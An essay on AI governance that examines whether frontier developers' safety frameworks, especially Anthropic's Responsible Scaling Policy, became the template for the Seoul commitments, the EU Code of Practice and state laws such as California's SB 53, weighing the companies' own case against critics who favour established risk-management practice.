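# Race to the top: whether AI developers' safety policies became the model for law

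## Company safety frameworks and the rules said to follow from them

A safety framework is a published document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company explains how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models, such as helping someone build biological weapons. These companies are called frontier developers because they train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The first frameworks appeared in 2023, and governments have since taken up the idea in international pledges, an official European code and the laws of three American states.

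Anthropic is also a safety-focused developer, in that it gives reducing the risks of AI as a reason for building frontier models. Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped its own policy would start a "race to the top", in which other companies would introduce similar policies and these would eventually become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws. More generally, a race to the top is a process in which one company's safety practices push rivals, and then governments, to adopt similar or stricter ones. The last step is codification, which turns a voluntary practice into a written public rule. Codification may not have needed a company to go first, since many non-developers also work on AI risk. Non-developers are people or bodies that do not train frontier models, such as evaluators, universities, charities, standards bodies and governments.

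### A worked example: biological weapons

The earliest safety frameworks went by the name of responsible scaling policies, or RSPs, where "scaling" means building models with greater capabilities than before. METR, a non-profit evaluator that then had the name ARC Evals, published a description of the idea in September 2023, and Anthropic adopted its own RSP in the same month. ("The RSP", without further qualification, is Anthropic's.)

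The central part of an RSP is the if-then commitment, the developer's promise that if a model shows a specified dangerous capability, specified safeguards will be in place before work continues. The level of ability that triggers this requirement is the capability threshold. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* gives an example.

Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous bioweapon today, but few people have it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might make that expertise widely available by giving a would-be terrorist detailed guidance on laboratory protocols. The developer in the example therefore commits to evaluations, which are tests of whether its models have this ability.

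If a model turns out to be able to help with a bioweapon, the developer needs two protections. The first must prevent any user, inside or outside the company, from getting that help. METR mentioned usage restrictions, monitoring, and training the model to refuse, and it wanted very high reliability. The second is security for the model's weights, the numbers that result from training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can try to train the refusals away. The developer must therefore be confident that no malicious actor could steal the weights.

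If protection against misuse is inadequate, the developer must not deploy the model, even internally. If security is inadequate, withholding the model is not enough, because a thief can steal the weights without a public release. The developer must then secure the existing weights as well as it can and develop no more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. With both protections in place, it may continue. METR allowed this because such capabilities seem likely to arrive together with very beneficial ones, for instance in medical research.

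All of this depends on evaluations that work. METR conceded that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new and might not produce measures that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In October 2023, after some readers worried that its page gave the opposite impression, METR edited the page to make clear that RSPs were no substitute for regulation.

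Anthropic arranged the safeguards in its RSP by AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 required stricter safeguards than ASL-2 and was meant for more capable models. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood models that capable. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy.

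### Who writes the rules, and what follows a breach

A company policy, a pledge to governments, an official code and a statute can contain very similar wording about thresholds and safeguards, but they differ in who writes them and in what happens to a company that does not follow them.

A company writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it. When it falls short of the framework, the public often learns this from the company itself. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year of its RSP on the page where it records changes to the policy. It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. The delay was small, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses. But Anthropic also judged for itself that they posed minimal risk. In October 2024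 it relaxed the rule it had broken, extending the interval to six months in the next version of the RSP.

Companies have also made safety pledges to governments. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 (the Seoul commitments). The copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies probably influenced the wording. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the commitments' light touch to likely negotiation with AI firms in the weeks before the summit. The commitments are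 voluntary and carry no penalty, though a company that breaks them can expect criticism. Signatories also promised to explain publicly any change in their approach.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is harder to classify. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and elsewhere took part. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a signatory may withdraw at any time. But the Code is a way to show compliance with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, whose duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in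 the Code, and may face more requests for information.

Breaking the Code is therefore not itself an offence, though it may be a sign that a company has broken the AI Act. That has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. As the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains, the Commission can now request information, access to a model for evaluation, or the withdrawal or recall of a model. It can also require a company to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. Signing the Code can still affect a fine, because under the provision in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission takes commitments in codes of practice into account when it sets the amount.

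California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), provides for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation against frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Violations include a developer's failure to comply with its own safety framework, so a document that the company wrote can acquire the force of law. That document need not be the company's best-known policy. Anthropic, for example, addresses such legal requirements through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

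Federal law can also preempt, or displace, a state law on the same matter, even if the state's lawmakers still support it. Under one of its own clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light-touch national law that would preempt state AI laws.

### Three strengths of rule

Writing a company's practice into law may preserve much of it or very little. A rule about safety frameworks can require three different things, and separating them helps show how much of the practice the rule preserves.

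A **duty to publish** is a duty to have a safety framework and make it public. The Seoul signatories accepted this duty when they committed to publishing a framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France. A developer could satisfy a rule that required only this with a few pages of general principles that didn't mention bioweapons.

Under a **duty as to content**, the framework must also cover topics specified by law. SB 53 lists ten, including how the developer defines and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and secures unreleased model weights. In METR's example, the developer would have to explain its approach to each of these, but could still decide where the threshold lies and how strong the security should be. SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so a precise framework constrains the developer more than a vague one. The developer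 may change the framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

A **duty to meet a safeguard** concerns the protection itself. The clearest example is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in a chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Under Measure 4.2, signatories proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models) are acceptable. Otherwise, they must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again before going further. This is close to the pause in METR's example. Measure 6.2 similarly requires signatories to put in place security protections that meet a stated goal, including those in an appendix or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The company keeps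 some discretion, because it defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk and sets the security goal, taking account of what its models can do.

How much a rule demands is separate from whether it has legal force. In the Seoul commitments, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can keep its risks below their thresholds. This is worded as a duty to meet a safeguard, but there is no penalty for breaking it. SB 53 has penalties, but the framework provisions it enforces mostly require developers to publish a framework and specify what it must contain.

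### The main instruments

New York and Illinois have passed statutes similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, but its duties on safety frameworks and outside audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The date of the Illinois governor's signature comes from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). For the EU, the table draws on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code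 of Practice* and *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| Date | Event | Kind of instrument | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's RSP, version 1.0, takes effect | Company policy | Anthropic |
| 26 September 2023 | METR publishes its description of RSPs | Proposal by a non-developer | METR |
| 21 May 2024 | Companies make the Seoul commitments | Pledge to governments | UK government |
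| 15 October 2024 | RSP version 2.0 takes effect | Company policy | Anthropic |
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice appears | Official code | European Commission |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53 | Statute | Goodwin |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP version 3.0 takes effect | Company policy | Anthropic |
| 27 March 2026 | Governor Hochul signs the final RAISE Act | Statute | Davis Polk |
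| 6 July 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs the Illinois law, SB 315 | Statute | Levi and colleagues |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models begins | Statute | European Commission |

Did AI companies' safety policies, especially Anthropic's, become the model for these pledges, codes and statutes, or could non-developers have written much the same rules? And how much of what the companies first promised became law, above all the promise to stop when a safeguard is missing?

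## The case that developers lead and the law follows

Most of those who argue hardest for the race to the top either work at Anthropic or helped to design policies like its RSP. They argue that when one company adopts a demanding safety practice and still competes, rivals can more easily copy the practice and governments can more easily require it. They do not think voluntary action is enough, and they believe company policy must eventually lead to law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that no one should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution. Even if most of them behave safely, one that does not can put the public at risk.

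### Anthropic's theory of change

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its RSP in February 2026, it said it had hoped the original policy would make its staff treat certain safeguards as urgent, because the company could not train or launch a model without them. It had also hoped the policy would start a race to the top.

Anthropic also hoped that the capability thresholds would create agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. Some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, would probably be too hard for any company alone. Anthropic hoped that by then the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help coordinate the response.

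Two and a half years later, Anthropic concluded that the pressure on its own staff had worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard for deployment, which is mainly about chemical and biological weapons, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that check what users send to a model and what the model produces, and block dangerous material. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, believes the company would not have made its models as hard to misuse without something very like the RSP. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made that help easier to get. He was less sure that the goal deserved all the effort that went into it. Both accounts come from insiders, but insiders could observe these events directly.

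Anthropic also counted the spread of safety frameworks as a success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, and some companies built classifiers against bioweapons. Anthropic wrote that the principles behind these voluntary standards "have helped to inform the development of early AI policy", citing SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice.

That claim is fairly modest, since it credits several companies' standards and "helped to inform" allows that other sources may have contributed a lot. Anthropic described the new rules as requirements to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which is little more than a duty to publish. This description understates the EU Code, which also contains duties to meet a safeguard. Anthropic also didn't cite any drafting history to show that officials had worked from company documents.

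Anthropic was franker about what had failed. The thresholds had produced little agreement about risk, because it was often unclear whether a model had crossed one. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a large trial of real laboratory work, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite the uncertainty, but it could hardly use the same evidence to persuade everyone else to do so.

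Government action had also been slower than Anthropic hoped, as politicians gave more weight to competitiveness and growth. The safeguards the RSP described for more capable models were also starting to look impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic pointed to a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers. RAND judged that level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic therefore rewrote the RSP to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

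The record is mixed even by Anthropic's own account. Other companies and governments adopted the idea of a safety framework much more readily than they agreed on when a model is too dangerous to release. Yet that agreement was supposed to turn one company's caution into joint action.

### How one company might influence another

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of why a rival would copy a costly safety practice. Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that one company proves it can work responsibly, and "market-like forces" then push the rest of the industry to do the same. He does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe version.

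Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people, he writes, joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it is implicit and decentralised.

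The mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei does not say what X was in any actual case, or which company changed its behaviour. A rival could also become "more interested" in a practice, or talk about it more in job interviews, without adopting it. The pressure is weaker on a company whose preferred recruits don't care about X. Records of what rivals did after losing candidates would be much better evidence than the impressions of the chief executive whose company hired them.

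Publishing safety methods is a more direct route, because a rival can use them without changing its motives. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview, Amodei gave the example of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to look inside AI models and understand why they do what they do. Anthropic paid for a team to work on this for about four years, while it had no commercial value, and published the results for others to use. Amodei also argues that publishing detailed risk analyses improves public oversight of the industry.

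In the same interview he applied the argument to safety frameworks. Anthropic was the first company to have an RSP, he said, and within a few months "the other companies all followed suit". He added that Anthropic also follows when a rival does something great. Establishing who led therefore requires tracing where each shared practice started, not just counting the practices companies now share.

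Amodei thinks the effect is stronger for the leading company, which can "pull others upward with more force", though other companies can still have some influence. But he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A safety-focused developer that builds the best model may make its safety practices more attractive, but it also gives rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

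Amodei can point to some restraint. Anthropic held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. Stanton reports that in November 2026 Amodei described two newer steps. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models. It also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (roughly, making a model behave as its developers intend). These delays are real disadvantages for a company in a fast-moving market. But we cannot tell from them how much Anthropic has sped up the field at other times, and Amodei offers no estimate.

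Anthropic's latest attempt to lead in this way is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training processes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to this in September and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord had advocated similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits the theory, but Amodei does not show that Anthropic's example caused the accord. He also takes the precedent from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, so Anthropic did not invent the practice, even if it was the first AI developer to adopt it.

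### From prototype to law

Leading by example cannot force other companies to follow, and supporters of RSPs planned from the start for regulation. In 2023 METR called voluntary policies a "testbed" for later rules. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong RSP within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while the developers learned from following them. Eventually regulators would have field-tested practices to start from and experienced people to hire. METR thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves, and it did not expect regulators simply to copy the companies.

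Bioweapons illustrate the case for a testbed. A legislator can require a developer to test whether its model would help a novice make one, but it is harder to specify how. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes an ideal experiment in which people without expertise try to produce and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks that involve similar difficulties but use a harmless substitute, which is slow and expensive. Or they could ask the model questions about biology, which is quick, but the questions are much easier than the real task. Someone has to decide which tests are good enough, how hard to try to bring out a model's full ability, and how much margin to leave before the danger point. Karnofsky argued that companies and others could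 experiment with such details before governments settled on rules.

Karnofsky's three goals for RSPs were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, create a testbed for regulation, and build common knowledge about risks and what to do about them. Getting companies to pause AI development voluntarily was never one of his core goals. He hoped that voluntary practice would serve as a floor for regulation, so that governments would start from what companies already did and go further if the political will to reduce AI risk was strong. If it was weak, he thought the voluntary practices might be the best that anyone could get.

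Karnofsky thought the commitments could work even if companies were able to break them. A company would try to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard, and a government could more easily require a safeguard that many companies used or publicly supported. The theory therefore does not assume that companies will always keep their promises, but a company can still lower its standard before any law fixes it in place. By 2026 Karnofsky thought that the duty to have something like an RSP made up a substantial part of the most promising regulation, but that governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions.

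Anthropic put the same idea to governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, where Amodei described RSPs as a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it. He hoped governments would turn the best elements of several companies' policies into systems of testing and auditing, with oversight, and that companies and countries would build on each other's ideas. He did not want governments to write Anthropic's policy into law word for word, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect.

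A year later, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* made a more definite proposal. It argued that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether a company was following its RSP. As a simple first step, it proposed requiring companies to publish RSP-like policies and the results of risk evaluations, with some means of checking their accuracy. Because a company could satisfy such a rule by declaring very weak practices, Anthropic suggested that regulators might also specify the threats a policy must address or the standards it must meet. These three options correspond roughly to duties to publish, to include certain content and to meet a safeguard. Anthropic was uncertain which of the stronger mechanisms would work best, and it wanted the rules to be flexible and simple.

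The proposal also gave governments a part in the race to the top. They could ask companies about their RSPs, compare the answers, and hold a company to account if its policy fell obviously below the best practice of others. This makes the theory more convincing, because it no longer depends only on recruits and customers noticing which company has the better policy.

By 2025 Anthropic was also presenting law as a way to stop companies from weakening their safety practices. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It argued that without the bill, companies with increasingly powerful models might have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning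 such commitments as models became more capable. On this argument, a law can be worth having even if it requires nothing new of the leading companies when it passes. But a law can preserve only the practices it covers, so a disclosure law will not by itself keep a particular safeguard in place.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic sought disclosure first. In 2023 and 2024, he recalls, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. Transparency would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write precise rules. Amodei thinks the time for those rules has now come. He wants a system similar to aviation regulation, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block the release of models that pose unacceptable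 risks.

People outside the companies have described a similar path. Wildeford writes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that rigorous aviation safety rules developed over decades, through industry experience and voluntary standards that gradually became law. AI companies' own policies could likewise grow into commitments made with governments, then best practice, and finally binding rules if too few companies followed that practice or it proved inadequate. The aviation precedent supports the general idea but not the timetable. Amodei himself complains that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may take to act.

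### Five links that the evidence can test

The claim that developers lead and the law follows combines several claims, and some may be true while others are false. They are:

1. The developer originated the content of the safety framework.
2. Rivals adopted similar content because of that developer.
3. Public rules took their content from the companies.
4. Non-developers would not have supplied the content as well or as soon.
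5. The result reduces risk.

The best evidence of who originated the content is in early drafts, acknowledgements and older proposals. Anthropic's claim would be stronger if the if-then structure, or details like the AI Safety Levels, appeared first in its own work, and weaker if non-developers had already described the same elements. Publication dates alone are a poor guide. Anthropic's RSP took effect a week before METR published its description, but METR had already been consulting several parties about the idea. Amodei told the 2023 summit that the Alignment Research Center, of which METR was then part, had first suggested such policies. The claim that Anthropic adopted an RSP first is therefore better supported than a claim that it invented the idea. Even so, a company that puts someone else's idea into practice may do a great deal to spread it.

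We would expect a rival's framework to appear a few months after Anthropic's if the rival copied it, but also if both companies were responding to a third party. Karnofsky, for example, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 that he had been privately encouraging companies to adopt if-then commitments. Strong evidence of Anthropic's influence would include statements by a rival's staff that Anthropic's policy prompted theirs, or the rival's adoption of a distinctive feature soon after Anthropic introduced it. Records showing that the rival was already working on its framework, or that a government had asked for one, would be evidence against that influence.

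Karnofsky found that the early frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind overlapped significantly but differed in their terms and details. Google DeepMind's, for instance, did not specify which safeguards went with which capability level. Such differences make close copying unlikely, though one company may still have prompted another to write its own framework.

Similar wording and testimony from the people who drafted a rule would both help show whether it came from company policies. For SB 53, some of that testimony is in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, which describes the bill both as codifying voluntary commitments by companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and as enacting the recommendations of an expert working group that Governor Newsom had convened. Both descriptions can be true, especially if the experts had studied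 what companies were doing. Cases where company practice and outside advice differed are the most informative, because there we can see which one the legislators followed.

Anthropic lists SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU Code among the measures it has advocated, and Amodei says it helped to pass the three state laws. This lobbying does not show that the laws took their content from company practice, because a company can help to pass a bill whose content came from someone else. A bill can also take its content from a company's example without the company lobbying for it.

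Responsible scaling may also have reached the law without going through the companies. In September 2023, METR was already citing discussions of the idea by a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary, as well as by Anthropic. If officials got the idea from METR, its later appearance in law would be weaker evidence of developers' influence.

**Whether non-developers could have written the template.** This claim is the hardest of the five to test, because it concerns something that did not happen. It also matters most to the case for building frontier models to influence the rules. If a university or an evaluator could have written the same template just as soon, nobody needed to train a frontier model to get it.

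Some evidence suggests that developers lead and the law follows. In 2024 the main proposals for turning safeguards into specific practices came from AI companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A developer can also show that a safeguard is affordable in a commercial product, while an outsider proposing it can only predict this. Karnofsky says policymakers find it easier to require what companies already do. Wiener seems to have valued this kind of demonstration. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he praises Anthropic for showing that a company can lead in both responsible practice and product performance.

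The claim would be much weaker, however, if non-developers had written comparable templates without such experience, or if legislators had adopted detailed rules that no company had tried. There could be some evidence on both sides, since outsiders might be able to write a good rule and still need a developer to prove that it is workable.

Amodei holds Anthropic's strategy to a demanding standard. In his view, it succeeds if the overall risk from AI is lower than if the company had never existed. That comparison has to include any acceleration of AI development caused by Anthropic's competition at the frontier, as well as the benefits of its safeguards and of the laws it influenced.

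Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, so the evidence must be indirect. It would help to know whether classifiers stop determined attackers, whether companies protect their model weights better than they otherwise would have, and whether any company has held back a model at real cost because its framework or a law required it. Evidence that rivals sped up in response to Anthropic would count against the claim. So would evidence that companies met the new rules by producing documents without changing what they did, or that weak rules replaced stronger ones that legislators would otherwise have passed.

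## The case that outsiders could write the rules, and that copying companies makes weak law

Critics of the race to the top make two complaints. Some argue that nobody needed a frontier developer to design a safety framework, because engineers in nuclear power and aviation worked out how to manage severe risks decades ago. Others argue that a law modelled on company practice requires only what companies already do, and may take the place of a stricter one. Someone can hold both views, but they rest on different evidence and are harder to combine than they look.

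### What ordinary risk management would have required

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with practice in older industries. They found that the companies generally did not build on the risk management literature, or even refer to it, and left out important steps without clear justification. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk.

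They worry most about the omission of a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. In American aviation the regulator sets this level. Failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of non-stop flying by a single plane. A capability threshold does not specify how much risk may remain once the stronger safeguards are in place. METR's bioweapons example required very reliable safeguards but did not require anyone to say what yearly chance of an attack would be low enough. Campos and colleagues fear that without a risk tolerance, the risk will keep rising as models improve and the safeguards become less adequate.

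The companies also did not make even rough numerical estimates of risks or search for risks systematically. A developer that tests only for the dangers on its list will miss others. Campos and colleagues propose that developers start with every risk in the published literature and drop one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. Experts inside and outside the company would then probe the model without a fixed list. They might notice, for example, that a model able to read very long documents can learn biology from them that it did not learn in training.

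Their replacement starts from the tolerance and works backwards to what the developer should measure. Ideally the tolerance combines a probability with a severity, such as less than a given chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. Where nobody can quantify the severity, a described scenario can take its place, as in no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then maps the steps by which its model could lead to that harm, and experts estimate the probability of each one. The developer tracks the danger with a key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and the safeguards with a key control indicator, such as how often users get around them each month.

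The risk tolerance and the model's level of danger together determine the minimum level of control, and any two of the three determine the third. In a hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. A more capable model would need better security to stay below 1%. If the developer cannot provide it, development must stop until it can. An RSP provides for a similar pause, but here the pause follows from a stated limit on risk, and an outsider could check the reasoning.

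Campos and colleagues also divide responsibility inside the company. A named manager owns each risk, a chief risk officer who owns none of them challenges the managers, and independent auditors test whether the system works. Most of the analysis happens before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), researchers at the AI Now Institute, take the complaint further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which covers AI in defence and critical infrastructure, where formal safety standards already apply. They object most to who is choosing the acceptable level of risk. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed some of the first methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society should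 decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life.

Starr worked during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West do not accept that competition with China excuses AI companies from the same discipline. They accuse the companies of "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established methods with vaguer ones under the same names. One of their examples is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They make the same accusation against organisations focused on AI safety. In their view, a template from METR would have been little better than one from Anthropic, because neither has a democratic mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear.

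### How the defenders of RSPs reply

Two defences of RSPs from October 2023 bear on these criticisms, although both respond to earlier critics. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had been involved in drafting the company's policy, wrote *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped to refine the idea of RSPs, wrote *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023).

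Neither claims that the first policies were rigorous. Christiano called the specific evaluations in Anthropic's RSP "extremely rough and preliminary" and wanted better ones with a clearer relationship to risk. He valued the policy for tying definite test results to definite actions. He also thought the ASL-3 threshold was low enough that the chance of a model crossing it before any irreversible catastrophe was well over 90%. By this reasoning, a threshold can be useful even if nobody knows the exact risk on either side of it.

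The demand for numerical limits is harder to meet in AI than in aviation, which has a long record of flights and failures to learn from. There is no comparable record of catastrophes caused with the help of language models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls limits on risk more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies define both, use the risk limits to help set the capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that linking a test score to an amount of real-world harm remains challenging.

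This is a good reason not to trust the estimates very far, but a weaker reason to leave out the tolerance altogether. A company that decides its safeguards are good enough has already accepted some level of risk, and a written figure would let other people see and dispute it. I think the critics are right about this, and the companies could have published a figure in 2023 without better ways to measure risk.

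Hubinger had a partial answer to the question of how to search for unlisted risks. He expected most dangerous capabilities to rise together, so that measuring any of them would give warning of the others, and he noted that researchers could test whether this was true. He also believed that careful engineering could make capability tests reliable. That looks optimistic now that Anthropic has admitted that even a large laboratory trial left it unsure how dangerous its models were in biology. A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that a model could pass every test anyone has thought of and still cause a catastrophe nobody has thought of. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem and hoped that future tests would examine how a model works on the inside, though no one knew how to build them.

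His better argument was about adoption. In his experience, approaching companies before governments had produced much more progress, though he saw no reason not to do both. The strictest conditions in an RSP apply only to future models, and companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. METR designed RSPs as a first step that safety-concerned companies could take themselves. A regulator or a university could have written a more rigorous document in 2023, but it would have needed a law or a company's consent to get that company to follow it.

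Risk management is an old discipline, but it was also less ready for use than one might expect. Campos and colleagues published their framework in February 2025, more than a year after the first RSPs, and wrote that nobody had yet studied in detail how the usual risk management steps apply to AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says standards for AI risk management are so new that company frameworks will inevitably have shortcomings. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers and others still make comparatively little use of established approaches for frontier AI.

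The SaferAI proposal also borrows from the work it criticises. It credits the if-then logic to Karnofsky, cites Anthropic on how often to test a model, and recommends OpenAI's published account of testing GPT-4o as a foundation for open-ended probing. These borrowings only partly help the developers' case. Karnofsky was writing for the Carnegie Endowment, and SaferAI produced a more demanding framework than the companies had without training a frontier model. Judging whether older standards already contained most of the same material, and whether anyone could have adapted them sooner, requires looking at documents that predate the RSP.

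### How a floor could become a ceiling

Karnofsky hoped that company practice would serve as a floor for regulation, but critics fear that it will become a ceiling. Legislators who start from the companies' documents are working from measures the companies have already accepted, and the companies had reasons to choose measures that are cheap, flexible or easy to withdraw. Frontier developers depend on investors who expect a return, so even a sincere company has trouble proposing a rule that could keep its best model off the market. Once a modest law has passed, the companies can point to it when someone proposes a stronger one, and politicians can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem.

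The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the most concrete version of this argument in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI welcomes SB 53 as a first step towards transparency, but objects to what the law would leave out if Congress copied it for the whole country.

SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check whether a company is keeping its commitments. ARI expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and therefore to reach only fairly egregious cases. The law also sets no standard for the commitments. ARI thinks a large company could say it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and could drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new policy. A company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has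 no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. In the terms used earlier, ARI is asking for a duty to meet a safeguard and for someone to verify that companies meet it.

On verification, SB 53 stayed closer to company practice than to the advice of outside experts. Senator Wiener's office traced the bill to both the governor's expert group and the companies, but ARI quotes the experts' report as finding that transparency alone is not enough. The experts cited the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, and wanted independent verification of companies' claims. Governor Newsom, who had commissioned the report, said the bill "does a little, not enough".

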